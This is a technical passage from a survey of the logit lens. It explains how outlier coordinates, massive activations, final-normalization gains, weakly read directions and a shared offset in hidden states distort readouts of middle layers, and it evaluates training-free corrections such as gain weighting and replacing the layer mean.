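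Trained models do have gains this small. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, studied a model with 24.6 billion parameters in which coordinate 304 is large at nearly every token. Most gains in the model are close to 1, but the gain at coordinate 304 falls as low as 0.004. They argue that the model uses such coordinates to control the size of the others, and they prove that

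$$\|\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\|_{\mathrm{rms}} \le \max_i|\gamma_i|\,\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \varepsilon^2 r^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the outlier's gain relative to the largest gain. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, a larger outlier lowers this limit on the normalized state.

Two retrained versions of the model support this explanation. The first multiplied each coordinate by an additional learned factor before the normalization. The largest value in the residual stream fell from 1,960 to 988, while one coordinate's factor rose to 7.19 and its gain fell to 0.06. The amplification had moved from the stream into the weights, and the gain still suppressed the coordinate afterwards. The second version added a learned gate after each normalization that could rescale the result directly, and its most extreme gain was only 0.73.

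Qiu and colleagues also found coordinates of this kind in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, which have no prominent massive activations. A model without spikes at the first token may therefore still have shrinkage at other positions. But a lens uses only the final normalization, so its user needs to check the gain of that normalization rather than the gains inside the layers.

### Why middle layers are worst affected

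Because the last layers cancel massive activations, these distort middle-layer readouts but rarely the model's own output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list the attention and MLP blocks that write and cancel the spikes. Converted to layers, their list shows how many readouts contain the full spike:

| Model | Layers | Spike written in | Spike cancelled in | Readouts with the full spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
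| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 | 29 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 | 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 | 28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 | 33 |

The layers in between learned to work with the spike, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that these layers give its coordinates less weight when reading the stream. The final normalization and the unembedding never received the spike during training, so they were not trained to ignore it.

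The table applies only to the few positions that have massive activations. In the usual grid of layers and positions, these activations would distort the first column and perhaps the columns for some punctuation marks, while a rogue dimension distorts every column.

Models also differ greatly in the size of their outliers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the largest values grew gradually and reached only 30 to 40 in the final layers. Where middle layers had very large values, one or two directions explained 50 to 90% of the variance of the hidden states. In the models with gradual growth, explaining that much variance took hundreds of directions.

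The low values for Llama-3-8B are surprising, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that nearly every token in this model develops a massive activation when it comes first in the input. The two studies may have measured different token positions, so a check for outliers should include the first token.

### Covariance across the layers of Pythia 12B

Outliers might explain why middle layers are hard to read, but they are not the only difference between those layers and the last. Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. They compared two layers' matrices $A$ and $B$ by

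$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F},$$

the cosine similarity of the matrices treated as long lists of numbers. Two outlier coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison from there on.

Outliers can strongly affect this measure. Suppose that Pythia's 5,120 coordinates vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that in a later layer one of them has a standard deviation of 100. The similarity of the two layers is then 0.02, although the other 5,119 coordinates behave identically. Conversely, two layers that share the outlier look almost the same even if everything else has changed.

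When Belrose and colleagues removed the two coordinates, the sudden break at layer 4 disappeared, but the covariances still drifted smoothly, becoming less similar the further apart two layers were. The covariance often also changed sharply at the final layer, the one for which the unembedding was trained. A logit lens can therefore give a distorted readout of a middle layer that has no outliers.

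Covariance does not depend on a coordinate's mean, so a large but constant coordinate does not affect it. That coordinate still shrinks the rest of the lens readout as much as an equally large one that varies.

### Last-layer outliers and common words

In some models, outliers contribute directly to the output. Macocco and colleagues gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and recorded the predicted first token of the next word. They then set either the last-layer outliers or all other coordinates to zero:

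| Model | Outliers | Accuracy | Without outliers | Outliers only | Different tokens predicted | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
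| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Because the ablation apparently takes place after the final normalization, it measures the outliers' own token scores and not their effect on the scale.

Without their outliers, the first five models all predict a wider range of tokens. With only the outliers, they predict a small set of very common tokens, such as "in" and the comma in Llama or "the" in OLMo 2. A few of these predictions are correct, since "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the correct tokens.

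Macocco and colleagues also plotted how often each token was predicted against its frequency in Wikipedia, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions are proportional to frequency. Pythia's slope fell from 1.35 to 0.74 without the outliers, and OLMo 2's from 1.24 to 0.64. The full models thus predict common words too often, and the models without outliers mostly not often enough. (Some excess is natural, because the most probable next token is often a common word even when the probabilities are right.)

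The preference comes from the unembedding. Many of the columns that multiply outlier coordinates correlate clearly with token frequency, while those that multiply ordinary coordinates correlate with it only a little. Macocco and colleagues measured the effect by splitting each logit into an outlier part and a remainder, much as in the formula above. When Pythia predicts a token that its outliers favour, the 36 outliers contribute about 5 logits, roughly as much as the other 5,084 coordinates together.

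Such a model could still predict rare words in two ways. The outliers might reverse their effect in suitable contexts, or they might always promote common words but be outweighed by the other coordinates. Macocco and colleagues tested this with tokens that the model predicts equally often with and without outliers, such as "States". In the contexts where Pythia predicted "States", the outliers still added about 5 logits to "the" and only a little to "States", but the other coordinates added enough to "States" to make it the top prediction.

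The outliers in these models therefore act much like a constant term that favours common words, similar to GPT-2's normalization bias. In OLMo 2 their contributions are negative, but less negative for common words, which has the same effect because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

The remaining three models show that a dimension can have extreme values without serving this function. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the favoured tokens add up to almost zero. With only its four outliers, OPT predicts "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 passages, but this looks like a default that appears when everything else is missing. Stable-12B loses much accuracy without its outliers, but it then predicts fewer different tokens, not more, and its outliers favour no particular word.

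### What an earlier readout leaves out

Most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so what a lens reports at earlier layers depends on which parameters produce them. Macocco and colleagues looked for unusually large entries in the parameters that could do so. In Pythia-12B, outlier coordinates account for 16 of the 52 such entries in the final normalization's gain, 20 of the 39 in its bias, and 25 of the 43 in the second-strongest output direction of the last MLP. In Llama-3-8B, only the last MLP seems to produce the outliers.

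Pythia's large gains are consistent with the tiny ones that Qiu and colleagues found. Macocco and colleagues selected coordinates that are extreme after the normalization, and a coordinate with a gain of 0.004 would usually be too small to qualify.

A lens always applies the final gain and bias, so in Pythia part of the push toward common words remains at every layer. In Llama, the push should be absent before the last layer, so the lens should report rarer, more varied tokens there, as the model did without its outliers.

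However, a last layer can also suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, as Stolfo and colleagues describe for a neuron in Pythia 410M. The model otherwise favours common tokens too strongly, so the neuron brings its predictions closer to the true token frequencies. A lens applied before that layer does not include this correction.

Pythia-12B's training history is further evidence that outliers are only one way for a model to favour common words. After 500 steps, the model had a single outlier but already predicted words such as "the" and "and" too often. By step 4,000 it had 38 outliers, including 11 of the final 36. Removing the outliers lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points at that stage and by 3.3 points at step 16,000. The model apparently shifted an existing preference into these coordinates, so a lens user cannot assume that common words in a readout come from outliers.

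### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

An outlier's effect on the reported tokens depends on how strongly the unembedding weights its direction. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, examined this in LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. He folded the gain into the unembedding, sorted the directions of the residual stream by singular value and called the 5% with the smallest values "dark". The direction with by far the largest singular value closely tracks token frequency.

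In the 13B model, the MLP of the fourth layer gives the first token a very long, almost completely dark vector. This vector stays until the last few layers replace it with a prediction. In terms of the split above, the outlier shrinks the other coordinates but adds little to the token scores for its length. A tiny final gain would make its contribution this weak by shrinking the coordinate's column in the folded matrix, but Cancedda did not separate the gain from the unembedding.

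To find out what the dark part of the stream does, he removed it after a given layer and measured the loss on 405 short texts. Removing it after the early layers sharply raised the loss. When he instead swapped the dark parts of different texts at the same position, the sharp rise disappeared. The swap changed every position except the first, because the first token's state is the same in every text. Deleting the dark part at the first token alone brought the rise back. The first token's dark vector, which serves as an attention sink, therefore mattered most.

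The loss was much less sensitive to removing other weakly read directions. When Cancedda kept the dark part but removed the 25% of directions with the next-smallest singular values from the middle of the 13B model, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

Other tokens are less affected. On average, the dark part of their states is less than 0.75 times as long as the rest, and a ratio of 0.75 would shrink the readable logits by about 20%. The exceptions are tokens that many later tokens attend to, about 3% of the cases examined. The dark share of their states grows considerably from around layer 13, so their readouts should become flatter too. Their states do not resemble the first token's, and it is unclear whether they also serve as sinks.

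An outlier can determine the top token even if the unembedding amplifies its direction only weakly. In the LLaMA2-7B estimate above, the spike is about 150 times as long as the rest of the state, so it would contribute larger token scores than the rest unless the unembedding amplified its direction about 150 times less. A "dark" direction is one in the lowest 5%, and it can still affect the scores.

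The work of Xu gives another reason for caution. As an earlier section described, changes along the smallest singular directions move the logits little but alter the prediction disproportionately. The reason becomes clear from two ways to measure a change $\delta_t$ in the logits of a vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$D = \frac1V\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2, \qquad F = \frac12\sum_{t<t'} p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2.$$

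$D$ measures how far the logits move and weights every pair of tokens equally. $F$ approximates the KL divergence for small changes and weights each pair by its probabilities. A singular value measures only the kind of effect that $D$ does. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half. If the first logit rises by a small amount $\epsilon$ and the second falls by as much, $F$ is $\epsilon^2/2$ and $D$ is $2\epsilon^2$. If the logits of two very unlikely tokens changed by the same amounts, $D$ would be just as large, but $F$ would be almost zero.

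Outlier coordinates do not explain this result, since it persisted after Xu removed the 16 coordinates with the largest mean square or variance. It disappeared at high softmax temperatures, which spread the probability over many tokens. An outlier that flattens a readout has the same effect as a higher temperature, so it should reduce the influence of weakly read directions on the probabilities. Those directions can still change which token ranks first, because temperature does not affect the ranking. Xu tested only final states, so the result may not hold for earlier layers.

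### Evidence from lens readouts

The evidence for the separate effects comes mostly from the last layer, where the lens and the model's output coincide. Macocco and colleagues used ablations to measure outliers' own scores there. Stolfo and colleagues measured shrinkage with frozen-scale experiments, but for entropy neurons rather than outlier coordinates. The fallback to the bias appeared when Katz and colleagues read out near-zero gradients. The formula implies all three effects for middle-layer states with outliers, but none of these studies measured their size in those states.

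*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* applied a logit lens to every layer of models with massive activations. On WikiText-2, the entropy of the readouts fell faster toward the last part of the network. Cancelling the spikes would have this effect, but so would a prediction that becomes clearer, and the experiment does not separate the two. Spikes also occur at too few positions to have much influence on an average over all tokens. The paper mentions only the unembedding when it describes this test, but it also mentions the final normalization for a second test, on multiple-choice questions. If the first test left out the normalization, a spike could not have shrunk the other logits.

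Belrose and colleagues suspected that the logit lens might predict poorly because it relies on outliers being present or absent, but they did not test this directly. Their closest result comes from Pythia 12B, where they trained a separate lens for each layer. Lenses trained on layers with the two outlier coordinates did worse on layers without them than lenses trained on layers without them did on layers with them, so a trained lens can come to depend on outliers. The logit lens has no trained map for each layer, so the direct way to test it is to compute $r$ and the outliers' own scores for each readout, using only the hidden state and the model's weights.

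## Anisotropy and the offset shared by all hidden states

Unrelated hidden states can resemble each other because they share a few outlier coordinates or a vector spread over many coordinates, none of which stands out. In both cases, the lens converts the shared vector into token scores that recur at every position in a layer.

### Average cosine similarity and the layer mean

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the anisotropy of a layer as the expected cosine similarity between the states of two randomly chosen words $x$ and $y$:

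$$A_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\cos(h_\ell(x),\,h_\ell(y))\big].$$

If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine similarity between those of random words would be 0. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then climbed to almost 1 in the last layer. Other similarities only make sense relative to this baseline. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than an average pair of random words.

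Because $x$ and $y$ are independent draws, the expected cosine equals the squared length of the average direction:

$$A_\ell = \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{h_\ell}{\|h_\ell\|}\Big]\Big\|^2.$$

A high average cosine therefore always means that the states share a vector once they are scaled to the same length. At $A = 0.6$, this shared vector is 77% as long as a state, and the part of each state that differs from it is typically 63% as long (the squares of these fractions add up to 1). At $A = 0.99$, the figures are 99.5% and 10%.

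To see the effect on the lens, split each state into the layer's mean and a deviation, $h_\ell = m_\ell + \delta$. The logits become

$$z_v = \frac{u_v\cdot m_\ell}{s(h_\ell)} + \frac{u_v\cdot\delta}{s(h_\ell)} + w_v\cdot\beta.$$

The first term ranks the tokens in the same order at every position, and only its size varies with the scale. If one averages the states after the division by the scale instead of before it, the term is exactly the same in every readout of the layer. (LayerNorm first removes any part of the offset that is equal in all coordinates. That part raises the cosine similarity of the raw states but never reaches the logits.)

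For example, let two positions have the states $(1,-1,10,0)$ and $(-1,1,10,0)$. Their mean is $(0,0,10,0)$ and their cosine similarity is 0.96. Tokens A, B and C read the first three coordinates, all gains are 1 and there is no bias:

| State | Logits of A, B and C | Top token |
|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.20, −0.20, 1.98 | C |
| Second position | −0.20, 0.20, 1.98 | C |
| First position, mean subtracted | 1.41, −1.41, 0 | A |
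| Second position, mean subtracted | −1.41, 1.41, 0 | B |

With the offset, both readouts assign C a probability of about 78% and look nearly identical, although the two states differ in exactly the coordinates that separate A from B.

A shared vector is not in itself an error. Final states have a mean too, and the model learned its unembedding with that mean present. A problem arises when a middle layer's mean differs from the final one. In a model whose stream is a plain sum, the difference is the average of everything that the later layers add:

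$$m_L - m_\ell = \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\big[F_k(h_{k-1})\big].$$

The logit lens sets the later layers' updates to zero, so it uses the middle layer's offset instead of the final layer's. High anisotropy does not itself distort the readout if the final states have the same offset, or if the offset barely affects the logits through the effective output matrix.

### An offset in a few coordinates or in many

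The average cosine does not show which coordinates contain the offset. Suppose states with 768 coordinates share an offset of length 11. If the offset is all in one coordinate, that coordinate has a mean of 11 and is easy to find. If it is spread equally over all 768, each has a mean of about 0.4, and a search for outliers would find nothing.

Each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity, described in an earlier section, distinguishes the two cases. By the formula for $A_\ell$, this contribution is the square of the coordinate's entry in the average direction. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates dominated in their four models and concluded that anisotropy is not a global property of the space. But after they removed five coordinates, the average similarity was still up to 0.25, which allows a shared vector half as long as the states.

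Another common diagnostic is the number of principal components, the directions of greatest variance, that together explain 98% of the variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report both numbers for 21 models, including these:

| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
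|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same average cosine, but their states vary in very different ways. The component count can't be used to locate the offset, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first and so describes only the deviations from it, and because a single component can combine all coordinates. Massive activations might explain the count of 2. Qwen3-8B has values in the thousands through most of its depth, and a few first tokens with such values would supply most of the variance.

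Holmström and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify which of ten languages a state came from. In the layers where two components held nearly all the variance, a classifier given only those components did no better than chance, while one given the rest of the state was right 96 to 99% of the time. The information about language in these layers is therefore almost entirely in directions that account for little of the variance. A lens weights each direction by its size and by the effective output matrix, regardless of how much information about the language that direction contains.

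### Rare tokens and the optimizer

Early explanations of anisotropy start from the way training changes the unembedding. When the correct next token is $t$, the gradient of the loss for the row of token $i$ is

$$g_i = -(\mathbb{1}[i=t] - p_i)\,y,$$

where $y$ is the normalized final state. Training moves the correct token's row toward $y$ and all other rows away from it. A rare token is hardly ever the correct one, so training pushes its row away from one state after another, and rare tokens drift together.

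*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) showed that this account is incomplete. The probabilities sum to 1, so the gradients of all rows sum to zero, and plain gradient descent would leave the mean row where it started. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. For a token's row, this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam therefore enlarges the updates of rare tokens relative to those of common ones, so the updates no longer sum to zero and the mean moves.

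To test this, they gave all tokens the same divisor in Adam and trained models with 125 to 760 million parameters on 5 to 20 billion tokens. The length of the mean embedding was 0.63 to 0.82 times the average embedding length with ordinary Adam, and 0.01 to 0.03 times with the shared divisor. The loss was slightly lower with the shared divisor in eight of the nine settings, so these models did not need the offset to predict well.

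This is strong evidence about embeddings, but a vector $\mu$ shared by all rows of the unembedding does not affect a readout's probabilities, because, like centring over the vocabulary, it shifts every logit by the same amount. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) subtracts $\mu$ from all rows after each training step to keep the logits small. An offset in the hidden states, by contrast, adds a different number to each token's logit. The two offsets are linked in models that use one matrix for input and output, because every token's input embedding then adds $\mu$ to the residual stream.

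### Self-attention and dominant directions

Rare tokens do not seem to be the only cause of anisotropy. If they were, models that read characters or bytes should have almost none, but Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found high average cosines in at least one layer of every such model they tested. Models that work purely on characters or bytes seemed to have even higher values than those that also use words or word pieces. In speech transformers, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which do not rely on attention, had almost no anisotropy.

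Godey and colleagues suggest that attention favours a shared offset. When they added the same vector to all inputs of an untrained BERT layer, its attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. As BERT's attention sharpened during training, its average query and average key moved along a common line, in the same or opposite directions. The model could therefore learn an offset because it sharpens attention, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from these observations which causes which.

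Calling anisotropy "inherent" to attention is too strong. Two of their image transformers, MiT and ViT, had low anisotropy despite using attention. Conversely, *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model without attention.

Godey and colleagues also tested whether anisotropy comes from a shared offset by correlating each layer's average cosine similarity with the length of its mean hidden state. They found no significant correlation in GPT-2. However, lengthening all hidden states by the same factor lengthens their mean without changing their cosine similarities, and GPT-2's hidden states do get longer with depth. So the result is compatible with an offset in every layer.

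*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer account that combines token frequency with the training dynamics of all layers. It argues that gradients mostly strengthen the directions in which states already vary, so an early imbalance reinforces itself. In ten models, the researchers identified these directions from early checkpoints, then divided the gradient's squared size along them by its squared size along an equal number of other directions. In the middle layer of OLMo-1B, this ratio fell from 59 early in training to 22 late in training. In EuroBERT-610m, it fell from 21 to 2.3.

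Part of this result follows from the calculation, because the gradient of a linear layer is a product of an error signal and the layer's input, and so tends to be large wherever the input varies strongly. Bernas and colleagues also subtract a mean before the test, so they explain why deviations from it concentrate in a few directions, but not why the states share an offset. The literature calls both anisotropy.

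Some of the disagreement disappears once these quantities are separated. Adam's treatment of rare tokens explains the offset of the embeddings, and outliers explain much of the average cosine in the later layers of some models. Neither fully explains the offset of middle-layer states, which is the one that matters for a lens. Current models differ widely. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examined the embeddings of six recent models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. Anisotropy doesn't seem to harm the models. Among the families Holmström and colleagues tested, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had average cosines of 0.99 and were the best at transferring a task learned in English to other languages.

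### The offset in GPT-Neo

GPT-Neo, on which the plain lens fails, has an extreme offset in its embeddings. In the 125-million-parameter version, embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean vector has a length of 11. The average cosine similarity between embeddings is 0.93 and drops to 0.0024 once the mean is subtracted. The part of an embedding that distinguishes one token from another therefore has a length of only about 3, since $\sqrt{11.4^2 - 11^2} \approx 3$.

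GPT-Neo uses the same matrix for input and output. Write each embedding as $\mu + \delta_v$, and multiply the embedding of an input token $x$ directly by that of each token $v$, leaving out the normalization:

$$(\mu+\delta_x)\cdot(\mu+\delta_v) = \underbrace{\mu\cdot\mu + \delta_x\cdot\mu}_{\text{same for all } v} + \underbrace{\mu\cdot\delta_v}_{\text{same for all } x} + \;\delta_x\cdot\delta_v.$$

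Only the last term links the two tokens. For $v = x$ it is about $3^2 = 9$. But if a token's embedding extends 0.8 further along the shared direction than the input token's, the middle term gives it about $11 \times 0.8 \approx 9$ more points, whatever the input. This multiplication nearly always returns the input token in GPT-2 Small, but in GPT-Neo it always returns the token with the longest embedding.

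The same could happen in later layers. The offset stays in the residual stream until some layer cancels it, and if only the last layers do so, every earlier readout contains the same misplaced scores. This would fit the unlikely tokens that the plain logit lens produces for GPT-Neo.

This evidence does not prove that the offset is the only cause, or even the main one. The lengths come from the embeddings of the smallest model, not from the middle layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. If the last layer only cancelled an offset, the extended lens should work well because it keeps that layer, but it helped only partly. In Pythia, the covariances of the states also change from layer to layer, which a change in the mean alone would not cause. A direct test would replace each layer's mean with the final layer's and measure how much the readouts improve. The learned offset of the tuned lens, described in a later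 section, makes a similar correction.

### Systematic token bias

If an offset favours the same tokens in every readout, the preference should survive averaging over many texts. The bias measure of Belrose and colleagues can detect this. With $\bar q_\ell(v)$ and $\bar p(v)$ for the average probabilities that the lens at layer $\ell$ and the model give token $v$, the systematic token bias is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\log_2\frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}.$$

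The 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B mean that the lens underestimates the probability of the tokens the model predicts by a factor of 16 to 32, on a geometric average. The 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B correspond to a factor of only 1.005.

The bias is also a lower bound on the average KL divergence at individual positions, because averaging two sets of distributions can't increase the divergence between them. However, a lens can be biased without an offset being the cause. A lens that gave all of GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens equal probability would be biased too, because real text uses some tokens far more than others. If the model's average distribution had an entropy of 10 bits, this uniform lens would have a bias of $15.6 - 10 = 5.6$ bits. Flattened readouts and a fixed preference for the wrong tokens can therefore produce similar biases. Listing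 the tokens with the largest ratio of $\bar q_\ell$ to $\bar p$ would help distinguish the two.

### Betting against the lens

Belrose and colleagues conclude that one cannot read the readouts of such a lens, layer after layer, as a belief that the model updates on new evidence. A rational agent cannot expect its own probability to move in a particular direction. If it expected to raise the probability tomorrow, it should raise it today:

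$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{\text{later}}(v)\,\big|\,\text{current information}\big] = P_{\text{now}}(v).$$

A biased lens violates this rule. Suppose it gives a token 0.1% on average, while the model gives it 3% and the token really does come next 3% of the time. A bet that pays 1 if the token comes next costs 0.001 at the lens's odds and returns 0.03 on average. Anyone who knows the bias can repeat the bet and expect to profit. (Belrose and colleagues invoke Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. The profit here is only an expected one, but that is enough for the argument.)

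The argument assumes that the model's average predictions are close to the true word frequencies, which is plausible. Kobayashi and colleagues found that GPT-2's average predictions were within 0.14 nats, or 0.2 bits, of word frequencies, which is small compared with 4 or 5 bits. For a single prompt, the example token's probability could therefore jump from 0.1% to 3% near the last layer without any evidence from the text, and the plot would look as if the prediction had formed late.

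But the argument applies only to the lens's numbers, not to the model. A layer could hold a well-calibrated prediction in a form that the lens reads with a constant error, just as a scale that always shows two kilograms too many still registers every change in weight. The bias therefore does not refute the idea that layers refine a prediction step by step.

A bias of zero would also not establish that the readouts are beliefs, because bias is averaged over all contexts, while the rule for rational beliefs applies to each context separately. A lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average distribution would have zero bias. So would a lens that overestimated the probability of "the" after verbs and underestimated it equally after prepositions, even though someone who saw the context could still profit by betting against it.

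Comparisons between two contexts at the same layer avoid the constant part of the error. Let $\tilde\delta_1$ and $\tilde\delta_2$ be the deviations of the two states from the layer's mean, both taken after the division by the scale. Then

$$(z_A - z_B)_1 - (z_A - z_B)_2 = (u_A - u_B)\cdot(\tilde\delta_1 - \tilde\delta_2).$$

The offset and the normalization bias both cancel when the logit difference between tokens A and B is compared across two contexts. This comparison can show that one context favours A over B more than the other does, even when the lens ranks the same irrelevant token first in both.

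## Corrections that need no training: gain weighting, standardization and removing directions

Some corrections need no training. They use only the model's weights and simple statistics, such as averages, to change a hidden state or the matrix applied to it. Most of them discard or reweight something the model uses.

### The last-layer test

At the last layer, an uncorrected lens reproduces the model's output. Let $C_\ell$ be a correction that changes the state at layer $\ell$ before the readout. The corrected lens keeps this property if, for every input,

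$$W_U\,N\big(C_L(h_L)\big) = W_U\,N(h_L),$$

apart from a number added equally to all logits, which softmax ignores. A correction that fails this test alters a readout that was already right. The altered readout may still be useful, for example to find tokens that a state favours more than an average state does, but it no longer shows what the model would predict. A correction that passes can still be wrong at every earlier layer.

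### Weighting by the gain

Gain weighting means projecting with $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ instead of $W_U$. A logit lens that applies the complete final normalization already does this, so gain weighting cannot improve it. Gain weighting corrects readouts that omit the gain, such as the original logit-lens plots or raw projections of weight vectors. When combined with the scale and the normalization bias, it passes the last-layer test by definition.

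The gain also matters when one compares two directions $a$ and $b$. Ordinary cosine similarity counts all coordinates equally. Two alternatives weight them by their effect at the output:

$$\langle a,b\rangle_\gamma = \sum_i \gamma_i^2\,a_i b_i, \qquad \langle a,b\rangle_W = (Wa)\cdot(Wb), \qquad W = C_V\,W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma),$$

where $C_V$ subtracts the average over the vocabulary. The gain appears squared because it multiplies both vectors. The second product compares the logits that the two directions produce. (For LayerNorm, one first subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates.)

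In the running example, the gain is $(0.5, 2, 1, 0.01)$, and tokens A, B and C read the first, second and fourth coordinates. Compare the states $(2,1,1,100)$ and $(1,-2,1,100)$:

| Weighting | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9995 |
| Squared gain | −0.49 |
| Whole effective output matrix | −0.996 |

The shared outlier makes the two states look identical, but the first gives B a higher logit than the other tokens and the second gives it a much lower one. Both weightings show this difference. The third coordinate has zero unembedding weight for every token, yet it still counts under the squared gain, though not under the whole matrix.

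The whole matrix is also the safer choice because moving a factor from the gain into the unembedding changes $\langle a,b\rangle_\gamma$ but not $\langle a,b\rangle_W$. Similarities based on the gain alone therefore depend partly on how the model stores its weights.

Even the whole matrix measures only one kind of output relevance. The squared length of a change under this product is the quantity $D$ from Xu's comparison of logit changes, which counts all tokens equally and so undervalues directions that separate the few plausible ones. To weight tokens by their current probabilities $p$, one can use

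$$\langle a,b\rangle_p = (Wa)^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)(Wb).$$

Half the squared length of a change under this product is $F$, the approximation to the KL divergence from the same comparison. But the weights now depend on the context, so the similarity between two directions does too.

All of these products assume that a coordinate means the same thing in an earlier layer as in the last. Hollowell's emotion vectors from Gemma-2-27B suggest this assumption fails in the first half of that model. Hollowell applied the final normalization and the unembedding to the vectors at every layer and recorded the rank of each emotion's own word among 256,000 tokens. The median rank was about 20,200 at layer 21 and 23,700 at layer 22, then fell to 5,400 at layer 23 and 3,900 at layer 24. The gain is the same in every readout, so the vectors must have changed.

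The early vectors were not simply noise. A random order would give a median rank of about 128,000. In the first 12 layers, the pattern of similarities among the 171 vectors also resembled the pattern at layer 31, with an agreement of about 0.89 (1 means identical). The early layers therefore distinguish many of the emotions, but in a form that the output components decode poorly. A rotation between layers would have this effect, because it preserves similarities but changes which coordinates the gain multiplies. If a coordinate with a gain of 82 carries unrelated information in an early layer, gain weighting makes the readout worse.

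### Subtracting or replacing the mean

Subtracting the layer's mean $m_\ell$ from every state removes the token scores that recur at all positions. In the example from the previous section, C led at both positions before the subtraction, and afterwards A led at one and B at the other. But mean subtraction fails the last-layer test, because if those two states came from the last layer, C would be the model's actual prediction at both positions and the subtraction would hide it.

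Enlarging the deviation to the standard length also makes readouts overconfident. At an average cosine similarity of 0.99, a deviation is about a tenth as long as the state, so enlarging it multiplies its contribution to the logits by about ten. Dividing by the scale of the original state instead avoids this.

To pass the last-layer test, one can replace the mean instead of removing it:

$$C_\ell(h) = h - m_\ell + m_L.$$

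At the last layer, the two means cancel. At earlier layers, the formula sets the later updates to their averages, whereas the plain logit lens sets them to zero. This addresses one source of the systematic token bias that Belrose and colleagues measured, but it may not remove the bias completely, because softmax and the division by the scale are nonlinear. In models whose residual stream grows strongly, the final mean is also much longer than an early state's deviation, so the early readouts all give nearly the same prediction.

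One can also subtract a baseline from the logits, after the unembedding. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how language models reason about code, does this for a different kind of readout. It moves a hidden state into a second, stripped-down prompt, lets the model continue from there and compares the logits of the digits. The second prompt by itself strongly favours the digit 1. Its most probable digit is typically about 15 times as likely as its least probable one, a difference of 2.7 logits. Subtracting the logits of a run without the transferred state removes this preference.

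The study's main result, that an answer becomes available in the hidden states before the model is ready to use it, held in all 16 models even without the subtraction, but comparisons between individual digits needed the subtraction. Similarly, a constant offset in a lens probably matters less for a trend across many examples than for deciding which token ranks first in one readout.

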